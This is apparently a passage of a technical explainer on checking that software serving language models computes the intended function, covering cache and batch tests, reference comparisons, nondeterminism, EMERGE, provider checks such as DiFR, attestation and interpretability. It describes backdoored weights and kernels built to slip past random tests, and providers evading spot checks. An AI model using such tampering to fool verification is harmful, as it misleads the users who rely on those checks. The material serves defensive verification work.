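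To test this, the user runs a text through the model in one pass, then token by token with storage switched on, and compares the logits. A difference may mean that the program gives new tokens the wrong position number, overwrites stored entries, or reuses some from an earlier text. A missing causal mask also causes a difference, because without it earlier tokens can attend to later ones in the single pass. NVIDIA's developer guide *Add New Models* includes a script for this comparison and recommends checking models at lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

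This test is best run with 32-bit numbers. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) had three language models solve school maths problems with and without storage. With 16-bit numbers, the two texts differed in every case, even when the program always chose the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed.

The two methods add up the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because 16-bit numbers are imprecise. Above 2,048, for instance, the common 16-bit format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves 2,048, while adding 2 at once gives 2,050. A tiny difference like this can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and all the text after that token may then differ.

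Even 32-bit results may not match exactly. Kim and colleagues measured a difference of 0.000185 in one correct model, while the faults they inserted produced differences of around 10. A user therefore has to choose a tolerance, but a wide range of values would catch faults of this size and still accept the correct model.

### Other texts in the batch

Servers usually process several texts at once in a batch. The texts share only the weights, so each text should get the same logits in a batch as it does alone, apart from rounding. Gwardys' tool torchtest2 checks this by replacing the first item in a batch with a copy of the second and testing whether the outputs for the other items change.

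The check found a fault in GCViT, an image model in the widely used library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and uses a query computed from the whole image in each window. With two images A and B and two windows per image, the assignment looks like this:

```
windows           A1  A2  B1  B2
correct queries   A   A   B   B
GCViT's queries   A   B   A   B
```

The programmer had used the function `repeat`, which repeats the whole list, instead of `repeat_interleave`, which repeats each entry, so the second window of image A got the query from image B, and the first window of B got the query from A. With this fault, processing the images one by one instead of in a batch of four changed the logits by up to 0.01, when their average size was 0.21. The correct function reduced the difference to 0.0000003. According to Gwardys, nobody could have seen the fault in the model's accuracy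 curves.

For some models, a program can prove that the texts in a batch don't influence each other. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation in the model's computation graph. If an operation adds one user's number to another's, the result carries both labels. The model passes if each user's output carries only that user's label.

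Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks and found leaks in 269. The checker reached neither verdict on the other 1,050; it needs tables of fixed size and a rule for every operation in the graph.

The 269 leaks all came from a form of quantisation that sets its scale from the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch. One text with an extreme activation can therefore change how the program rounds the numbers for the other texts. These leaks would probably be hard to exploit. Each proof holds for only one set of input sizes and assumes that the software runs the graph correctly.

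The method works because a computation graph has few branches. Küchler and colleagues write that in ordinary binaries, the same kind of analysis can usually only point out possible leaks because the control flow is too complicated. This is an advantage of a model's readable form over machine code, and it doesn't depend on understanding the weights.

### Comparison with a reference implementation

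A model can pass all four tests and still compute the wrong numbers. If a programmer forgot to divide the attention scores by 8, or used `relu` instead of GELU, later tokens would still have no effect on earlier ones, and the other rules would hold too. A user can catch such errors by comparing the program with a reference implementation, a readable version that they trust.

Modular's *Layer comparison* describes the procedure for the company's own inference software. The user runs both programs on the same token numbers, saves the activations after each layer, and looks for the first layer where the difference exceeds the tolerance. Differences in later layers don't help much in locating the fault, because those layers process the faulty numbers.

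In Modular's example, the embeddings match exactly and the numbers after the first layer differ by at most 0.00002 per cent, but after the second layer the largest relative difference is 97 per cent. The cause was a wrong activation function, which is applied between the tables of the feed-forward layer.

The place of the first difference narrows down the search:

| First difference | What to check |
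|---|---|
| embeddings | tokenizer, vocabulary, embedding table |
| queries, keys or values | order of the weights, division into heads |
| after the rotation for positions | RoPE settings, position numbers |
| attention weights | mask, division of the scores, stored keys |
| feed-forward layer | weight tables, activation function |
| normalisation | type of normalisation, the small constant that prevents division by zero |

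The largest single difference between the two lists of numbers is a better warning sign of a fault than their cosine similarity, which Modular's script calculates. Cosine similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, so an error that doubled every number wouldn't lower it. In the example, the faulty layer still scores 0.9994, and a user who looked only at this score could easily miss the fault.

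The guide *Debugging Numerical Divergence* from TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, gives typical sizes for harmless differences. With 32-bit numbers, the library's developers usually see differences below 0.00005 and investigate differences of 0.0001 or more. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, differences up to 0.01 are normal.

A user who isn't sure whether a difference comes from rounding or from a fault can repeat the comparison with 64-bit numbers. Rounding errors then shrink by a factor of about 100 million, while a difference caused by a fault stays the same size. Most users can't do this for a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because each of its 1.6 trillion weights would take up eight bytes.

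TransformerLens recommends starting with a single token, because most faults already appear there. With one token, however, the attention weight is always 1, so an error in the queries, the keys, the mask or the division by 8 doesn't affect the output. Finding those errors requires a text of at least two tokens.

Comparing the programs' replies is a much weaker check. Modular's *Logit comparison* notes that two programs can choose the same token from quite different scores. A matching reply may therefore hide an error. With 16-bit numbers, a different reply may come from rounding alone.

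A match also shows only that the two programs agree. Modular suggests the Transformers library as the usual reference, but Kim and colleagues found the leak between chunks in that library. A faster program that copied the faulty lines would have matched its reference at every layer and still failed the later-token test. Faults in only one program are also common. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), which compares models in Transformers and vLLM, reports eight previously unknown implementation problems.

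### An automated test suite

torchtest2, which Gwardys released in autumn 2026, runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model with one call, usually within a few seconds. Some of them concern the finished model, such as whether every input affects the output and whether two identical runs agree. Others concern training, such as whether each weight changes after a training step.

To measure how well the checks work, Gwardys inserted faults into healthy models one at a time. A fault counted as detected only if the tool failed the faulty model and not the healthy one. After tuning torchtest2 on 103 models, Gwardys froze it and tested it on 191 models from families it had not seen. The table compares it with the checks of an older library, torchtest, and with a monitor that watches 100 training steps for signs of trouble:

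| Inserted fault | torchtest2 | Older torchtest | Training monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of an input never reaches the model | 98% | 3% | 9% |
| a layer exists but never runs | 94% | 76% | 87% |
| the model ignores its attention mask | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| a layer mixes the items in a batch | 61% | 0% | 2% |
| dropout stays on after training | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| all 15 kinds of fault | 78% | 40% | 48% |

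Dropout sets random activations to zero, which is useful only during training. torchtest2 detected it in 70 per cent of cases, but the table omits these detections because torchtest2 reports them as warnings and the table counts only failures.

The overall figure of 78 per cent isn't very useful to somebody who only runs a released model, because about half of the 15 kinds of fault matter only during training. The individual rows are more useful. The tool missed 39 per cent of the faults that mix items in a batch, which is a considerable gap, though it gave a warning for many of these models. The two alternatives mainly look for training problems, so their low scores on the other faults are unsurprising. Gwardys both wrote the tool and chose the faults.

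torchtest2 failed 14 of the 191 healthy models in at least one of three runs. Gwardys judged eight of these results correct and five to be false alarms; the last came from the reduced size of the test model. Three of the correct results concerned language models that ignored their attention mask: YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant. This mask marks the filler tokens that programs add to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. If a model ignores it, the filler changes its predictions. A fourth model, FNet, also ignores the mask, but FNet has no attention and works this way by design.

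Many real faults are of kinds that torchtest2 cannot detect. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch problems that other researchers had collected from the programming help site Stack Overflow. Thirteen caused a crash, which is noticeable without a tool, and six were questions rather than faults. The other nine were silent faults, of which torchtest2 could in principle detect three, and it detected all three. A second collection contained 18 silent training errors. The tool could in principle detect three of these, and it flagged the two that Gwardys managed to reproduce.

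Most of the other errors were in the code around the model, such as the training loop or the data handling. Many of these don't affect someone who only runs a model, but some also affect inference. In one case, the code that prepares the input returned only the first item of a batch. The model itself worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Why random weights pass

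Most of the models in Gwardys' tests had random weights. Kim and colleagues also built a copy of Zamba2 with random weights, and it had the same leak as the trained model. Such a copy with corrected code would pass the later-token test without any training.

GPT-2 with random weights would write gibberish, but later tokens would still have no effect on earlier logits, and its stored keys would still match the recalculated ones. These rules hold for any weights, so a user can't use the tests to determine which weights the model has.

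A comparison with a reference implementation depends on the weights, because it fails if one program loads a table into the wrong place. If a model passes all the tests and matches a reference that somebody has read carefully, the user has good evidence that its form is right. But both programs run the same weights, so if these contain a backdoor, the activations will match at every layer even when the trigger phrase appears.

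The hand calculation has the same limit. A user can confirm that a query of (1, 0) gives the first token a weight of 0.670, and could recompute every attention weight in GPT-2 this way. They would then know how strongly each head attends to each token, but not what it has learned to detect.

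## Does the software that runs the model compute the published function?

A user who has read a model's code knows which function it should compute, but compiled kernels in a library such as PyTorch produce the actual numbers, and hardly any users read those kernels. Kernel developers also deliberately change the computation to make it faster or cheaper to run.

### Merged kernels and model compilers

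A graphics processor often spends more time moving numbers to and from memory than calculating with them. GPT-2's feed-forward layer, for example, multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies GELU. With one kernel per operation, the first kernel writes 3,072 results per token to memory and the second reads them back. A merged kernel applies GELU before writing the results, which avoids one write and one read.

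Merging also makes a model harder to check, because the intermediate results never reach memory, so a user can't compare them with a reference. For instance, if a kernel merges a convolution with `relu`, a user can't run the single-pixel test on the convolution alone.

Programmers write some merged kernels by hand, and model compilers such as TensorRT and TorchInductor generate others. According to *ProCerDCL*, a paper on testing these compilers (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the compiler first turns the model into an intermediate form and merges operations there, then adapts the result to a particular chip and produces machine code. It may reorder additions along the way, which changes the rounding and occasionally the model's answer.

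Li and colleagues measured how often compiling a model changes its answer, mostly on networks that classify images. They added random noise to an input many times and counted how often the original and compiled models gave the noisy copies different labels. Their method accepts an input if the evidence shows that the two models disagree on at most 0.1 per cent of such copies. Of 840 checks, it accepted 817, rejected 4 and reached no verdict on 19. Each acceptance covers only noisy copies of the input tested. A rejection proves that the models disagree, but the cause may be rounding rather than a compiler bug.

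### Quantisation

Quantisation changes the function. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.70, −0.34, 0.06 and −0.11. With four bits per weight, a program can store only 16 different values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7, which it multiplies by a shared scale of 0.1. The weights become 7, −3, 1 and −1, which stand for 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. If all four inputs are 1, the neuron's sum is 0.40 instead of 0.31.

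Quantising a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they take up to about a quarter, so a company that serves the model to customers has a good reason to do it. Comparing checksums may not reveal the change, because the serving software can quantise the weights while loading them, and the file on disk still matches the published one. In vLLM, this takes a single setting at start-up.

### Thompson's argument

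In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the programmer Ken Thompson described how a compiler can hide a backdoor that appears in no source code:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes again.
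3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and restores the original source.

The source code of the compiler and the password program now contains no backdoor, but the installed compiler inserts it into both whenever somebody compiles them. Thompson concluded that people can't establish trust in a program by reading its source alone, and noted that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode.

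A model's code depends on more programs to translate and run it than most software does: the Python interpreter, perhaps a model compiler, and the graphics processor's compiler and driver. Any of them could in principle detect a particular model and alter its results.

David A. Wheeler later devised a countermeasure for ordinary compilers. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit, the suspect binary contains nothing that the source doesn't, unless both compilers carry the same hidden code. A rough equivalent for a model is to run it on processors from two manufacturers with separately written kernels. The outputs won't match bit for bit, so the user has to allow a tolerance. The comparison also covers only the texts they try.

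### Why correct programs give different numbers

Computers store most fractions only approximately and round after every addition. The order of the additions therefore matters, even with the 64-bit numbers that Python uses:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

With 16-bit numbers, the differences are much larger, as in the earlier example of adding 1 to 2,048 twice. The order in which a kernel adds numbers can depend on how many texts are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which concerns a widely used inference program, explains that kernels split their sums into blocks differently for different batch sizes. On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The same prompt can therefore produce different logits a minute later, and if two tokens are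 nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen and lead to a different reply.

The AI company Thinking Machines attributed this variation mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. The company disputed the explanation many programmers had given, that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. In its test, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 80 different replies, although the software always chose the most probable token.

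*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can also change a model's responses. The effect is largest in models that write out long chains of reasoning, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

A user who demands identical outputs will reject some correct programs. If they allow a tolerance instead, they can miss faults that change the outputs by less than that tolerance.

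### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines also published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, 1,000 runs of the smaller Qwen3-8B gave identical results, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on rebuilding AI systems exactly.

The first version took 42 seconds for a task that took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, an increase of 62 per cent, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum about the post, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the developers of SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent.

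Some slowdowns are much larger than these averages. *CoRun* (2026) found that matrix multiplication could take up to 36.2 times as long with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request for reproducible output forced the whole batch onto the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56 per cent. DeepSeek, however, wrote batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and says that they reduce speed very little. If so, much of the slowdown comes from a lack of tuning, but DeepSeek is assessing its own software.

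Other researchers keep the ordinary kernels and control the batches. *CoRun* pads incomplete batches with dummy entries so that the batch always has the same shape when the model generates text. Most ordinary kernels then give a token the same result wherever it is in the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, but doesn't guarantee the same results for two different batch sizes. *LLM-42* generates text the fast way, then checks it with batches of a fixed shape and goes back to the last correct token if the results differ.

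These methods make outputs repeatable on one kind of hardware with one version of the software, but they don't ensure that the outputs are correct, since a faulty kernel can give the same wrong number every time. Conversely, *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of kernels written by AI agents, points out that a kernel can match a reference within the tolerance and still give slightly different results depending on the batch. Image generators have the same problem with batches, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known evaluation of a comparable fix for them.

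### EMERGE on GPT-2

If two programs are meant to compute the same function but round differently, a user can compare their operations instead of their outputs. A tool takes both programs as computation graphs and tries to show that each part of one graph computes the same function as some part of the other.

EMERGE, the tool behind *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the faster versions in vLLM. Its example is a part of GPT-2:

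1. **Record both programs.** EMERGE runs them on the same input and saves both graphs, together with the numbers at every step.
2. **Match the inputs.** Both programs receive the same token numbers and embedding table. One weight table looks different because vLLM stores it with rows and columns swapped. EMERGE discovers this by trying simple rearrangements until the values agree.
3. **Merge what follows automatically.** If two inputs are equal and both programs apply the same operation to them, the results are equal too. This settles the embedding, the addition of positions and the first normalisation.
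4. **Propose a rule.** EMERGE looks for steps that have different names but produced the same numbers, within a tolerance of 0.01. Transformers uses an operation called `addmm` where vLLM uses `linear`. Both multiply by a table and add a bias.
5. **Validate the rule.** If a solver (a program that proves or refutes logical formulas) can handle the operations, EMERGE asks it for a proof. Otherwise it tests the rule on random inputs.
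6. **Merge and repeat.** EMERGE treats the two steps as one from then on, which may make later steps match automatically as in step 3.

The rule from step 4 looks like this:

```
linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)
```

Here `a` is any input, `c` is the table and `b` is the bias. In the example, `a` comes from a normalisation, but EMERGE leaves that out of the rule so that it can reuse the rule elsewhere. EMERGE validates this rule with random tests. A second rule concerns two ways of cutting a table into three equal parts for the queries, keys and values. The solver proves this rule, provided the table is exactly three times as wide as one part.

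The two programs differ most in the attention step, which Transformers computes with several operations and vLLM computes with one merged kernel, `unified_attention`. The solver can't analyze the code inside this kernel, so EMERGE again relies on random tests. If the final outputs end up in the same group, EMERGE reports that the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, it reports the earliest step without a counterpart.

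Comparing a complete model took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to about six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. EMERGE has not yet been tested on models with 200 billion or more parameters.

### Faults that the comparison found

The researchers tried EMERGE on 13 faults that developers had already found and fixed. It detected ten, and for six of them it identified the exact faulty operation. In GPT-J, for example, it identified the step that rotates queries and keys by position. TTrace, an older tool that compares the numbers at each step, detected seven of the 13 and never identified the exact operation.

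EMERGE missed three faults. Two were in branches that the test inputs didn't trigger, and the third involved loading the weights, which happens before the graph starts running.

It also found eight unreported faults, and the developers confirmed all of them. They had fixed two by the time the paper came out and were reviewing fixes for the rest. One fault involved a GPT-2 setting that turns off the division of attention scores. With some of the faster attention routines, both Transformers and vLLM ignored the setting and divided anyway. The fault doesn't affect models that leave the division on.

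Another fault affected users with ordinary settings. The first generation of Qwen models rescales attention when a text is longer than the model's basic limit, and vLLM had left this step out. The omission would not have affected short texts, so a user who compared only short replies would have missed it.

Large models run on many processors at once. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that checks whether the version for many processors computes the same function as the simpler version for one. Scalify checks the model layer by layer and reuses its result for identical layers, so it can check Llama-3.1-405B in minutes. It found five new faults in Amazon's software and 17 of 19 known ones. Unlike EMERGE, Scalify depends on rules that people write in advance.

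### What random tests leave unproved

EMERGE used 86 rules across the five complete models it declared equivalent, counting a rule once for each model that used it. The solver had proved 64 of them. The other 22, which include most of the rules for attention, had only passed random tests.

Successful tests are limited evidence that software is correct, because they can miss rare faults. Li and colleagues calculate that if a fault affects 1 per cent of inputs, 100 random tests miss it with a probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Getting this risk below 1 per cent takes 459 tests. The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. A fault that appears only in texts of more than 100,000 tokens can go undetected however many short tests are run.

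Random tests are almost useless against deliberate tampering. An attacker could write an attention kernel that gives a wrong result only when one input has a particular value, like the altered convolution triggered by a pixel of exactly 0.7316. EMERGE would very probably accept the rule for this kernel and report that the two programs are equivalent.

The 64 proofs are limited because the solver works from a description of what each operation should do and uses exact arithmetic, without rounding. A proof that two ways of splitting a table are equivalent doesn't show that the compiled code for either one follows its description. In mixture-of-experts models, EMERGE also checks only the experts that the router picked for its test inputs.

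*Vosti* (2026), a paper on proving that inference is reproducible, lists several other tools that examine the kernels themselves. GPUVerify proves that the parallel parts of a kernel can't interfere by writing to the same memory at the wrong time. Volta compares optimised kernels with reference versions in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, but also treats numbers as exact. A user who combined such tools with EMERGE would still have to trust the final translation from PTX to machine code, where Thompson's argument applies.

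### Kimi K2 at different providers

Many people use open-weight models through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, so they can't inspect the software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking providers, reports that when Moonshot AI compared how well providers served its Kimi K2 model in 2025, some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to the reference.

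The percentage concerns tool calls, which are a model's structured requests for other software to do something. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the test for general use, describes it as an F1 score. Suppose the official service and a provider each answer 100 of the test prompts with a tool call, but only 65 prompts are in both groups. The provider's F1 score is then 65 per cent.

The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so even a correct copy won't call tools on exactly the same prompts every time. A score of 65 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 35 per cent of the answers were wrong. EvalScope treats about 73 per cent as a rough pass mark for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model. To the extent that this threshold applies to K2, the weakest providers were clearly below it and the best of this group were close to it.

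The test also checks whether the tool calls have a valid format, and chance is a poor explanation for errors there. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a programmer describes trying to match the official service, which had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 answers with no format errors. He called his first attempt, which used the published weights and an unmodified copy of vLLM, "broken".

In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, an update published with the Kimi K2.6 model in 2026, Moonshot AI reported that many complaints about poor results came from wrong sampling settings, so it now enforces the right ones on its own service. But it also tested a range of providers and found widespread differences from its own service that the settings didn't explain.

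The new version of the test has six parts. One checks that the provider applies the sampling settings, and another repeats the comparison of tool calls. A set of competition maths problems makes the model write very long answers, because faults in the stored keys and values, or damage from quantisation, often don't show up in short ones. The evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot AI promised a public ranking of providers, but the announcement contains scores only for its own service, so it doesn't show whether other providers have improved.

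A provider can also serve a model badly without knowing it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The software sometimes failed to choose the most probable tokens, and the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

### Recomputing a provider's output

DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks a provider's text against a trusted copy of the model. This can work even when the provider generated the text partly at random, if the user and the provider agree on a seed, the starting value from which a computer produces its random numbers. Both can then draw the same random numbers.

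After "tick", for example, the tick-tock network gives "tick" a logit of 1 and "tock" a logit of 3. Many inference programs draw a random number for each token, add it to the token's logit, and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose the seed gives 0.5 for "tick" and −0.2 for "tock". The totals are 1.5 and 2.8, so the provider should have returned "tock". If it returned "tick", the check gives that token a score of 1.3, the difference between the totals.

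Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so an honest provider's scores are almost always zero or very small. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The user averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from setups they consider correct. The trusted copy can process the finished text in a single pass, without generating it again.

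DiFR needed only about 300 tokens to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. It needed more for smaller changes, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the keys and values were stored in 8 bits. If a trusted copy of the model is already running, a 5,000-token check costs a cent or two at a few dollars per million tokens.

DiFR worked less well when the honest setups differed from one another. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, mixing two kinds of graphics processor made the normal scores vary so much that the standard version of DiFR could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. (The temperature controls how much chance influences the choice of tokens.) DiFR could detect this difference when the user's copy ran on the same hardware and software as the provider's.

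The Hugging Face Transformers version of a model differed from the vLLM version of the same model about as much as a version that stored keys and values in 8 bits did. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the user has to decide how large a difference to treat as noise.

Most commercial services don't let customers control the seed in a way that DiFR could use. A user can get around this by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling. However, a dishonest provider could serve the correct model for these requests and a cheaper one for all others. Users also can't apply DiFR to a closed model, because they need its weights.

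Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares activations. The provider compresses the activations for some tokens into a few numbers and sends them with the text. This version detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could therefore write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and send valid numbers.

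Neither version has been tested with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. The software predicts several tokens ahead, and the model then checks all the predictions in one pass. In theory, this doesn't change the probability of any reply.

The software that runs a model can fail to compute the published function, as Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*. In llama-cpp-python, the code that enforces a minimum length counted guesses as finished text even if the model later rejected them, so a reply could end too early. In a separate test on one prompt chosen in advance, speculative decoding changed the probability of a certain kind of first token by at least 60 percentage points. The model's logits can be entirely correct in such a case, because the fault is in the code that handles them afterwards.

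### Statistical tests on the output

A user who can't agree on a seed with the provider can still test whether the provider's replies look like the model's. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. In one, Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, the user collects many replies from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain. This test needs only text from the provider.

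The other test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one reply from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt, then ranks the provider's reply among them by its probability under the trusted copy. If the provider runs the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. A provider with a worse model will produce too many improbable replies.

These tests can't detect every substitution. Zhu and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish models with 8-bit weights from the originals. A provider may also be able to adjust its output to pass. Karvonen and colleagues showed this for an even simpler test, which measures how probable the text is on average under the trusted copy. They changed the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights so that its average matched the original's. The test then did little better than guessing, though DiFR still detected the quantisation.

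All of these tests, including DiFR, require the user to trust their own copy of the model and the kernels it runs on. They also assume that the provider handles test requests the same way as other requests. Spot checks are good at detecting a model that is always quantised, but they will almost certainly miss a provider that alters one reply in a million.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a user check which software the provider's server loaded. A chip in the server contains a secret signing key, built in by the manufacturer. When the server starts, the chip computes a checksum of the software being loaded and signs the checksum. The user verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the checksum with that of a program somebody has inspected. If this program also reports the checksum of the weights, the user can confirm the weights as well as the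 software.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the H100. The model runs at close to normal speed because the extra work is mainly encrypting data on its way in and out. The user doesn't need a copy of the model, so attestation can also cover closed models, provided that someone the user trusts has inspected the software.

The user has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. This is a serious weakness when the provider owns the machine. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using a home-made device attached to the memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a checksum for software that isn't running.

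A valid signature also doesn't show that the software is correct. If the inspected program contained the fault that EMERGE found in vLLM's version of Qwen, the chip would still sign the program's checksum.

### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can instead prove mathematically that it carried out the computation. It first publishes a commitment, which works like a checksum and ties the provider to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that these weights and the user's prompt produce that reply. The user's computer can verify the proof without repeating the computation, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

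The user then doesn't need to trust the provider's chips, kernels or compilers, because a wrong result would have no valid proof. The user still has to trust the cryptography, the program that checks the proof, and the translation of the model into a form the proof system can use. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so they usually prove the result of a slightly rounded version of the model.

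Generating proofs is still far too slow for everyday use, at least in the systems from 2024 and 2025 that Karvonen and colleagues cite. One took about 44 minutes per token for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds per pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Newer systems may be faster, but proving replies at the speed of a chat would require a speedup of many thousands of times.

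## What can be read from the weights themselves?

A model that passes the checks described so far runs the right operations on the right weights. The user still has to find out what those weights make the model do, and for this task machine code can become the easier of the two to read. An analyst can often point to the instructions in a compiled program that carry out a particular rule, but in a network the analyst first has to find the rule among the weights.

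### One rule in three places

Suppose a system follows the rule "if the text contains the word W, answer differently", and W is token number 4,711 in the vocabulary. In Python, the rule takes one line:

```python
if 4711 in tokens: answer = other_answer
```

A compiled version goes through the tokens and compares each one with 4,711. The comparison and the jump that follows it take up eight bytes:

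| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `81 ff 67 12 00 00` | `cmp $0x1267,%edi` | compares the current token with 4,711 (1267 in hexadecimal) |
| `74 05` | `je` | if they are equal, jumps five bytes ahead, to the code for the other answer |

These instructions have an address, so an analyst can pause the program there, see which texts trigger the jump, and switch the rule off by replacing the last two bytes with `90 90`, which do nothing.

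GPT-2 could follow the same rule without any such place in its weights. In the simplest case, one attention head gives W a high attention weight and copies information about it to the last position, where one neuron becomes active and changes the logits. Even this uses the 768 numbers in W's row of the token table, 196,608 weights in the head's share of the attention tables, and 1,536 weights going into and out of the neuron. All but the first 768 also process every other word. Training usually spreads a rule over several heads and many neurons, so setting any single weight to zero would hardly affect it.

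### Three features in two numbers

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network would be easiest to read if each neuron stood for one feature, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly because models represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

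Suppose that a layer has only two numbers and has to store three features. It can give each feature a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If several features are present, the layer stores the sum of their directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

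| Present | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, `relu` turns the two negative readings into zero, and the result is exactly right. When A and B are both present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out completely. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics in ordinary text.

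An analyst would make little sense of this layer by looking at one number at a time. If the first number is −0.5, it could mean B or C, and if it is 0.5, it could mean A with B, A with C, or a weak A. Programmers also sometimes pack several values into one number, but they do it in a way that lets the program unpack each value exactly.

The connections also become misleading. Suppose feature A should make the word "oui" more likely, so the network adds the first stored number to the logit for "oui". Feature A then raises this logit by 1, but B and C each lower it by 0.5 as a side effect. An analyst who lists the connections to "oui" finds three, although only the one from A is useful to the network.

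### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers have worked out the complete procedure that some very small networks use. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. They had trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which a programmer would write as `(a + b) % 113`. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

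The network does it with trigonometry. It treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

1. The token table turns `a` and `b` into the sines and cosines of the angles `w·a` and `w·b`. Here `w` is 2πk/113, and the whole number `k`, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle.
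3. The output weights score every possible answer `c` by how close its angle is to the combined one.
4. The network repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

Steps 2 and 3 use identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
score(c)    = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
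            = cos(w(a+b−c))
```

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and all others score lower, but some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.40 in total and the correct one scores 5.

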